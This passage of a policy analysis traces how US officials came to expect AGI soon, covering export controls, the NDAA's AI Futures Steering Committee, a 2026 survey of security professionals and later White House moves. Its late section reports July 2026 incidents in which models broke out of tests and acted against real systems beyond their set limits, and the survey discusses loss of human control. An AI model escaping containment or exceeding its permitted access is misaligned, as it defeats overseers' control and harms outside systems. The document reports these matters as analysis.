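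Ben Buchanan, a former White House official, dated his own conviction to between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, in ChinaTalk's late 2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He and others arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was what mattered. But he said that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that the government had justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

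Chris McGuire, who worked with him, told CFR that some colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility. They all thought the controls were worth having whether or not the laws held.

Tarun Chhabra, who led the NSC's technology team, said in September 2025 that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022 (ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). He said nuclear modelling and weapons design were just "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time", and that weapons work did not use chips on a scale that export controls would really affect.

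Chhabra's statement is the closest thing to conclusive evidence in the public record. He conceded that the argument officials found easiest to make was only part of their reasoning, and former officials gain little by admitting this. He had a reason to stress language models, though, because by then he worked for Anthropic, which makes them and wants tighter controls. He also gave no date for AGI, or any sign that the team had one in 2022.

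The Carnegie Endowment goes further than any of the three men, reporting that Biden officials saw restrictions on technology as essential to winning the race to AGI. But its report appeared more than three years after the controls, when "AGI" was a common term in Washington. Officials could have been using it for what they had called "very powerful AI" in 2021. The internal strategy paper from that summer would be better evidence than later interviews.

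The government's wording changed within a year of ChatGPT's release. When Commerce tightened the controls in October 2023, it wrote in the Federal Register (2023) that China wanted "advanced AI models" trained on the chips in order to surpass American military power. This rationale still did not depend on AGI. Perhaps officials could now say in public what they had believed all along, or perhaps they had become more worried about the models themselves over the year.

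The people who designed the controls seem to have believed that more computing power would soon make AI much more capable, and that this would matter in war. Neither AGI nor conventional military computing quite describes that motive. The belief is close to a belief in short AGI timelines, but someone could hold it and not expect AGI until 2045. The controls won wider support for other reasons. Helen Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people had never agreed on the goal of the controls, and that "one of the few things people could agree on was essentially 'China bad'".

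### Testing the accounts on five observations

**The staff networks formed before 2021.** CSET had been working on proposals for export controls since the first Trump administration. In summer 2020, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. Experts and policy entrepreneurs were therefore in place early, as both accounts require.

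But having such people in place was not enough. Buchanan recalled that Matheny had asked in the White House how many other technologies they could treat in the same way. They eventually did something similar in biology, but Buchanan knew of nothing else on the same scale. The people and their access were much the same for each technology, so chips must partly explain why AI was different. AI depended on them, and the United States and its allies controlled the equipment for making them.

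Rivalry with China was also rising early. The share of Congress's tweets about AI that concerned competition grew quickly between 2017 and 2019, although Schiff counted only 187 of them, against 413 on ethics and 417 on innovation. Rivalry passes its hoop test, but it had been growing for years before officials said much about AGI, so it cannot explain on its own why they began to say more.

**The controls came a month before ChatGPT**, so its release cannot have caused them. Kingdon's framework can still explain the timing through a different event. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan looks like a typical policy window, because a plan had been ready since the previous year and the sudden crisis weakened the case for waiting. But it was a window for China policy, and it persuaded no one that AGI was near. The networks explain who wrote the plan and what was in it, while the quarrel between agencies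 and the Taiwan crisis explain why the controls took until October 2022.

**Attention to AI rose sharply in 2023**, and Kingdon's framework explains that timing very well, better than AI progress alone does. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, in the first months of the pandemic. According to Buchanan, it helped convince him and others who were about to join the government, while most other people were focused on something else. ChatGPT later reached the general public. If technical progress drew officials' attention directly, they should have started holding hearings well before 2023. They seem instead to have responded to what they could see and try for themselves.

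**Insiders began giving shorter timelines to AGI around late 2024.** The main evidence is still what Ezra Klein's sources told him, and part of the change was just time passing. No new network or focusing event explains the rest. The 2024 election gave nobody a reason to expect AGI sooner. AI progress could explain it, since Todd describes a faster trend that began around 2024, though in early 2025 it was still unclear whether that trend would last.

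The December 2024 survey complicates this, because researchers who had published at leading conferences could read about the same advances, yet their median forecast still put a major mathematical result 30 years away. Perhaps people inside the laboratories saw the new systems earlier and understood them better. They may also have influenced each other, or had a commercial reason to be confident. Progress probably caused the change, but it changed minds much faster in some places than in others.

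**Officials split over AGI after January 2025**, and AI progress alone can't explain this, because the models did not get worse when Trump took office. But the people in office changed. Biden's technology advisers had come largely from CSET, while Trump's, according to Transformer, came from technology companies and investors. Michael Kratsios, for example, had been a managing director at Scale AI. This fits the advocacy coalition framework, which predicts that policy shifts when an election replaces the people in charge, even if hardly anyone changes their mind. Rivalry can't explain the split, because both administrations talked constantly about beating China.

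In the table, "strong" means the account led us to expect the observation and most other accounts did not. "Fits" means several accounts can explain it equally well.

| Account | Networks before 2021 | Controls before ChatGPT | Attention in 2023 | Shorter dates, late 2024 | Split after January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert communities | Fits | Fits | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
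| Policy entrepreneurs | Fits | Fits | Fits | No prediction | No prediction |
| Policy windows | No prediction | Against, unless Taiwan was the window | Strong | No prediction | Fits |
| Advocacy coalitions | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Strong |
| Rivalry with China | Fits | Fits | No prediction | No prediction | Against |
| AI progress | No prediction | Fits | Partly fits | Strong | Against |

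No account is strong on more than one observation. Adding up the cells in each row would be a mistake, because an account that makes no prediction hasn't failed, and one that fits everything may just be vague. The five observations also aren't equally reliable. The date of the controls is certain, but the evidence for the change in insiders' dates is largely what one journalist's sources told him.

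### A worked example of updating

The more likely an observation is under one account than under another, the more it favours the first. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

The claim that insiders moved their predicted dates for AGI closer in late 2024 can be used to compare two accounts of why people came to believe that AGI was near. They were responding to better AI systems on the progress account, and to advocates, donors and companies on the promotion account. Suppose someone considers only these two accounts and gives each a 50% chance. This person thinks there was a 60% chance that the dates would move closer at that time if progress was the cause, and a 20% chance if promotion was, since the promoters had been at work for years and could have succeeded at any time.

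The probability of the progress account after the observation is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

A critic could object that dates would have seemed to shorten anyway as the years passed. If this makes the observation 40% likely under the promotion account, rather than 20%, the answer falls to 60%.

| Starting probability of the progress account | After the observation | After allowing for the passing of time |
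| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 43% | 27% |

Someone who starts out sceptical of the progress account remains sceptical, but less confidently. The critic's objection about how surprising the observation would be if the progress account were wrong also makes a big difference. People who argue about this history tend to ask only whether the evidence fits their own view.

Many of the witnesses knew each other, so their combined evidence may be weaker than it looks. Suppose that three former officials each gave evidence three times as likely under one account as under its rival. If their evidence were independent, even odds would become 27 to 1, or about 96%. But Buchanan, McGuire and Chhabra worked on the same policy in the same building, and all three have reason to defend it. If they were repeating one shared recollection, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75%.

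### A combined account

Different accounts fit different observations, so it is natural to combine them. The networks explain who was ready in 2021, the policy window explains why attention rose in 2023, and technical progress explains why, in late 2024, insiders began to predict that AGI would arrive sooner.

This account explains why people came to take AI seriously at different times. GPT-3 could convince a specialist, ChatGPT a senator, and the newer systems of 2024 a laboratory employee. It also allows both evidence and influence to matter. The scaling laws could have been a good reason to expect powerful AI, and a foundation's money could still have determined which officials heard about them first.

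The drawback of the combined account is that it is much harder to prove wrong, because it can match each of the three observations to whichever of its three causes fits. If the chip controls had come two months after ChatGPT instead of one month before, a supporter would have credited them to the policy window. If insiders had moved their predicted dates for AGI closer in 2022, a supporter could have credited the networks. Because the account could have explained either sequence, the one that occurred gives it little support. It also doesn't explain the split after January 2025, unless the change of government is added as a fourth cause.

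Supporters of the combined account can make it testable again by saying in advance what each part cannot explain. If the networks mattered only for readiness, officials with no connection to them should rarely have raised advanced AI before the end of 2022, and emails or meeting notes could show whether they did. If the policy window raised attention but not expectations, officials who began to follow AI in 2023 should not have shortened their timelines that year. If AI progress changed officials' timelines in late 2024, those who tested new models themselves should have changed their estimates more than colleagues who only heard briefings about them. If both groups changed their estimates equally, the briefings would be the better explanation.

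## How durable the belief has been in government

Most of the officials known to have taken AGI seriously before 2025 worked for President Biden and left office in January 2025. Their departure is a useful test of accounts that explain the belief's arrival about equally well but imply different outcomes after those officials left.

These predictions were inferred from the theories after most of the outcome was known, so a correct one deserves less credit than a forecast made beforehand.

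### What each account predicts

Haas expected experts to keep their influence mainly by working inside institutions and helping to build new ones. The missile treaty in Adler's study stayed in force for thirty years, long after Wiesner and McNamara had left government. Likewise, the AI offices and procedures that experts helped create should go on shaping policy after the experts leave. The experts' influence should weaken if they stop agreeing with each other.

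On Kingdon's account, attention should fade once the policy window closes, so officials would have lost interest in advanced AI some time after 2023.

The advocacy coalition framework predicts that people who think AGI is near will keep believing it after they lose office, but that official policy will change when a rival coalition governs.

If policy entrepreneurs were responsible for the belief, it should last in each office about as long as they, or the people they placed there, remain. If rivalry with China was responsible, the belief should last as long as the rivalry, whoever is president. If AI progress was responsible, officials should keep adopting the belief as models improve, including those who have never met an advocate.

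More than one of these can be right, because a law can remain in force after everyone who believed in it is gone, and a president can revoke a rule without changing anyone's mind about AGI.

### The change of government

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report large training runs. A few days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. This change in policy is weak evidence about whether officials' beliefs about AGI timelines had changed, because the revoked order had never mentioned AGI or given a date for it.

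The tone changed just as clearly. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and argued that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. Both points are about how dangerous AI is and how government should treat it, so someone who expects AGI in 2027 could agree with them. That May, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years, so he clearly knew of the idea, though he may not have believed it.

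Sriram Krishnan's remark is much better evidence of disbelief, because the White House adviser was talking about the forecast itself when he said that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". However, he was only one adviser, and he spoke before the advances of 2026. Nobody has published a survey of what his colleagues thought.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, but with more emphasis on national security and foreign systems. Kalish concluded that the safety movement had gained no lasting influence over policy, and the order's revocation supports that conclusion. The centre is a partial exception, since a government with no interest in what frontier models could do would have had little reason to keep it.

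Some of the experts' vocabulary also survived. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that quoted the new order on dominance. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) single out the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI may not always pursue the goals people intend, a risk the drafters accepted in order to move faster.

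### How Congress put AGI into law

The clearest legal requirement concerning AGI dates from eleven months after Biden's advisers left. On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. A revised version became law on 18 December as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act.

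| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Duties that name AGI | All five | Four of six |
| Technology to study | The "current trajectory" of AI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons |
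| Money | Options such as purchase commitments and loans to help the Pentagon adopt AGI | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails, plus an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

In both versions the report is due by 31 January 2027 and the committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027. The deputy secretary of defence must publish the unclassified part of the report.

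The text of the law only partly supports those who call it a retreat from AGI because of the new name. The duties on technology, foreign rivals and threats still include AGI. Congress also added a new first duty, to write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. The missing definition of AGI is a more serious loss. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the provision, and the committee's members will have to choose one for themselves.

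The requirement to study forecasts comes closer than any other federal law discussed here to making officials form a view about when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't prescribe that view. An admiral who expects AGI in 2050 can analyse "multiple time horizons" as conscientiously as one who expects it in 2028, so both could support the provision, just as people with different timelines could support the 2023 computing threshold.

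Congress's deadlines may be better evidence of its expectations than the words it uses. A neighbouring provision, section 1533, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems it uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. Lawmakers who thought AGI would probably arrive in 2027 would be unlikely to have chosen those dates, although Congress gives agencies long deadlines on many subjects.

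### Whether the committee has met

Section 1535 required the secretary of defence to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and several under secretaries. These officials could act on the committee's findings, but they are already very busy.

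Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and no public report of a meeting seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so it may still have met the deadline. Even if the committee started on time, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due.

The law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and put off the hard decisions. They also note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems.

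The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council is a less encouraging precedent. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on a report by Congress's audit office, officials blamed other priorities, and the council still had no charter. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that they had problems during the gap which the council could have helped with. By February 2026, the office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts, which Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also reports. Section 1535 does at least require quarterly meetings, but the requirement will only help if somebody checks that they take place.

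On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) described the committee as "nascent" at that point. The letter, which Banks' office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is the most careful statement about timelines by a member of Congress discussed here. Banks wrote that many experts thought AI might soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research, but that nobody knew whether this would happen quickly or slowly, and that the department should prepare for both.

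Banks wanted the committee to find out whether AI that improves AI could give one country a lasting lead, and whether China's leaders were aiming for that. He also asked how similar Chinese officials' beliefs about advanced AI were to American ones. American officials had for several years heard about a Chinese race to AGI mostly from other Americans, so the question was overdue.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wanted to go further. In June 2026 he offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the next defence act. It would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" with its own definition of AGI, war games and crisis plans. It would also require the Pentagon to assess the value of a central, highly secure project to build AGI, which recalls the Manhattan Project that the commission on China had proposed in 2024. A single member can offer an amendment,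 so this one shows that the idea still had support in Congress, but not how much. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House had passed its version of the act by mid-October, while the Senate's had only got through committee.

The influence of policy entrepreneurs is visible around section 1535 but hard to measure. Rounds was one of the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI who had Horizon fellows in 2023, but nothing shows that a fellow had any part in a bill he introduced two years later. Eric Gastfriend's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts the provision as a success in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, though advocacy groups have an incentive to overstate their successes.

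### A survey of 111 national security professionals

Laws and letters don't show how many officials privately think AGI is near. The best attempt to find out is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

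The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected them by 2035. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level in all domains, was 2038. Twenty respondents thought AGI would never lead to superintelligence.

The typical respondent's best guess was 2032, then about six years away. That is sooner than many people would have expected from generals and diplomats, but not quite a short timeline. Some respondents were close to having short timelines, and several wrote that their forecasts had shortened in recent months.

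They were more worried about control than about the date:

| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents chose 10% or higher |
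| Highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The median respondent saw a one-in-three chance of AI operating outside human control within a decade, but most put the chance of a huge catastrophe by mid-century below 10%. These second and third answers are consistent if "outside human control" includes small failures, such as an AI agent getting out of a test environment for an afternoon.

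The survey's most striking claim, that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, is weaker than it sounds. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and the limit they would accept. Of those, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range. Together that is 61%, or 34 people, which is fewer than a third of everyone who took the survey. The nine or so who chose the same range for both may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit.

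In the written comments, some respondents described loss of control as a gradual erosion of oversight, in which officials forget what they have handed over to AI and lose the skill to do it themselves. Others saw no procedure for acting on a warning sign. A vocal minority rejected the terms AGI and superintelligence, and several of them thought companies defined these words to attract investment. One respondent complained that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Helen Toner made a similar complaint in 2024, but this one came from a survey of the establishment itself.

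### What a sample like this can show

The institute recruited people through its professional networks, then asked participants to suggest others. People who care about AI are more likely to accept such an invitation and tend to know others who care about it, so 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute acknowledges that its recruitment method is a problem. It also received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and favours strict limits on advanced AI. That is a reason to look closely at the questions and at who was invited, though it doesn't show that anyone changed the answers.

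The survey's results could be far from the figure for everyone invited. If all 111 participants answered the question about AGI, about 89 of them expected it by 2035. If none of the 239 people who didn't take part agreed with them, the share among all 350 would be 25%, and if all of them agreed, it would be 94%. The true figure is probably not close to either extreme, but the survey doesn't show where it lies, let alone what the whole government thinks.

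The sample can support a count of people but not a reliable percentage. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a news report on the survey, uses the safer "dozens" in its headline. The survey shows that dozens of experienced people who have worked on national security now give dates for AGI and treat losing control of AI as a real possibility. It is also fairly good evidence that such people disagree, because the respondents differed even though they were chosen partly through their own contacts and so should be more alike than officials in general.

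However, the survey has no baseline, because nobody had asked these people the same questions in 2022 or 2024. The published results also don't separate those still in government from those who have left. If most of the believers were former Biden officials, the survey would show that they had kept their views after losing office, but it would show almost nothing about the current government.

### From the summer incidents to December 2026

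The survey closed six days before the first of several events that might have changed its results. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and affected another company's systems. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported incidents of their own over the following two weeks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe these as cases in which a model exceeded the limits set for it and acted against real systems. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

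These incidents fit Kingdon's idea of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release did, because they were sudden and harmful, and the problem was fairly obvious. By September the president and Congress were talking about advanced AI more than at any time since 2023, but they disagreed about it.

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). About a week later he was trying to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *Super Intelligence* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts this use of the phrase with its original meaning. Mentions of superintelligence in federal documents must have jumped that autumn, but researchers who count words can't tell from the jump whether officials expected machines to surpass people.

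Trump then signed an executive order and announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, so his position had changed little in the nineteen months since Paris. Six frontier model developers joined the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let industry leaders set up a body to regulate themselves.

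On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio, which put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of domestic technology policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). The task force's other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

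The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work. If the 120 days began that day, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the members agreed to ask the president's council of science advisers for a report on risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The president's own task force requested this work on model control a month after he had called the most extreme fears a hoax.

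That still isn't evidence of a belief in short timelines. A government can study how to control AI models because one escaped from a test in July, without having any opinion about when AGI will arrive. In his statement announcing the force, Trump said many people thought the technology would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He attributed that judgement to others and gave no date.

Early in November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

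Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in the other direction with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, *Reason* reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill alone doesn't show how soon its sponsors expect superintelligence. A ban is easier to justify if the thing banned might arrive soon, but people also ban things they consider remote, such as human cloning.

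Forecasters outside government became more alarmed that month. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

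In September, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues noted that their respondents' dates were close to those of professional forecasters, including this group. By mid-November the dates were no longer close. The respondents' median was 2032, while the forecasters now saw roughly even odds of something at least as capable before 2028. In 2024 Toner described a gap between people who expected AGI and people who thought it was science fiction. Among people who follow AI closely, much of the disagreement is now about a difference of four or five years in when it will arrive.

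### Whether the belief lasted or people learned it again

Officials in 2026 who expect AGI soon may have held that belief since the Biden years, adopted it from colleagues who held it then, or formed it themselves based on newer systems. If officials have to form the belief for themselves each time, whether it lasts depends on AI continuing to impress them.

A single survey of how many officials expect AGI soon can't show whether the belief persisted or arose again among different officials. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 officials expected AGI within ten years in 2024, and 300 do in 2026. The original 100 may have stayed in government and persuaded 200 colleagues. Or they may all have left in January 2025, and 300 of the officials who remained or replaced them may have reached the same conclusion after using the latest models. A 2026 survey would find 30% in both cases.

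The evidence so far is mixed. Several of the institute's respondents said they had shortened their forecasts within the past few months, which suggests that they were learning from new systems. Banks wrote in his letter that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the previous year. But his question about a lasting lead was already common in policy circles under Biden, and Harrigan's central AGI project closely resembles the 2024 recommendation. Lawmakers seem to have inherited many of the ideas and found new reasons in recent models to take them seriously.

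Estimates from the same people at different dates would settle much of this. The institute could survey its 111 respondents again every year and report separately on those still in government. Emails and briefing notes from 2023 would show which officials had already given a date for AGI. Researchers could also compare officials who stayed on with those who joined after January 2025 and never worked with Biden's team. If the newcomers expect AGI just as soon, picking up the belief from colleagues can't be the main explanation.

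The Pentagon committee offers an unusually clean test of how officials come to hold the belief. Its members are chosen for their rank rather than their interest in AI, so questioning them would avoid the survey's main weakness. Researchers could ask them when they expect AGI before they read the committee's report, and again a year later. If their estimates moved mainly after the report, they would be getting the belief from the institution, whereas if the changes mainly followed new model releases, they would be forming it afresh.

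### Which predictions held

| Account | Prediction for the years after January 2025 | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert communities | Their institutions outlast them | Partly held |
| Policy windows | Attention fades | Failed for AI as a whole, held for licensing |
| Advocacy coalitions | Policy turns with the government; people keep their beliefs | Held in 2025, less clear in 2026 |
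| Policy entrepreneurs | The belief goes when their people go | Fits the White House in 2025; not yet clear for Congress |
| Rivalry with China | The belief lasts as long as the rivalry | Cannot yet be judged |
| AI progress | Officials adopt the belief as models improve | Some support, no good measurements |

The coalition account works best for the change of government. The revoked order, the speech in Paris and the renamed institute all came within five months of the inauguration, and Ben Buchanan was still making his case in interviews after leaving office. But the same administration that dropped the old rules set up voluntary federal testing in June 2026 and a task force in October, without losing an election in between. The framework allows for this if an event inside the field, such as the July incidents, forced the change, but those incidents can't explain the testing order, which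 came before them.

Defenders of Kingdon's framework could easily explain its failure by saying that a second window opened in 2026, and they may well be right. The July 2026 incidents are a plausible cause of that autumn's activity, but they don't explain why Rounds introduced his bill in July 2025, when no comparable event had put AGI in the news and the White House was trying to focus on other issues. Nobody has yet counted hearings and speeches on advanced AI for 2025 and 2026, as Schiff did for earlier years, so it isn't certain that attention ever fell much.

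Only some of the experts' institutions lasted. The reporting duty rested on one president's order and ended under the next president. The testing office was useful to people who disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy, and it survived. Haas's other condition, that experts maintain their consensus, is harder to apply because they had never agreed on when AGI would arrive.

The entrepreneur and coalition accounts make the same prediction for the White House, where the advisers and the governing party changed together. Evidence from Congress could help distinguish them. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, but AGI entered the law that December through a bill from Rounds, a Republican. The entrepreneur account would be considerably stronger if former fellows worked on the bill, and weaker by about as much if Rounds's staff got the idea from reading about new models.

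The rivalry account faces the opposite difficulty, since its main condition never changed. Krishnan's scepticism already showed that rivalry isn't enough to produce the belief, but not whether the belief depends on it. Banks's letter and much of section 1535 are about foreign rivals, so Congress might well lose interest in AGI if relations with Beijing improved, but this can't be tested unless they do.
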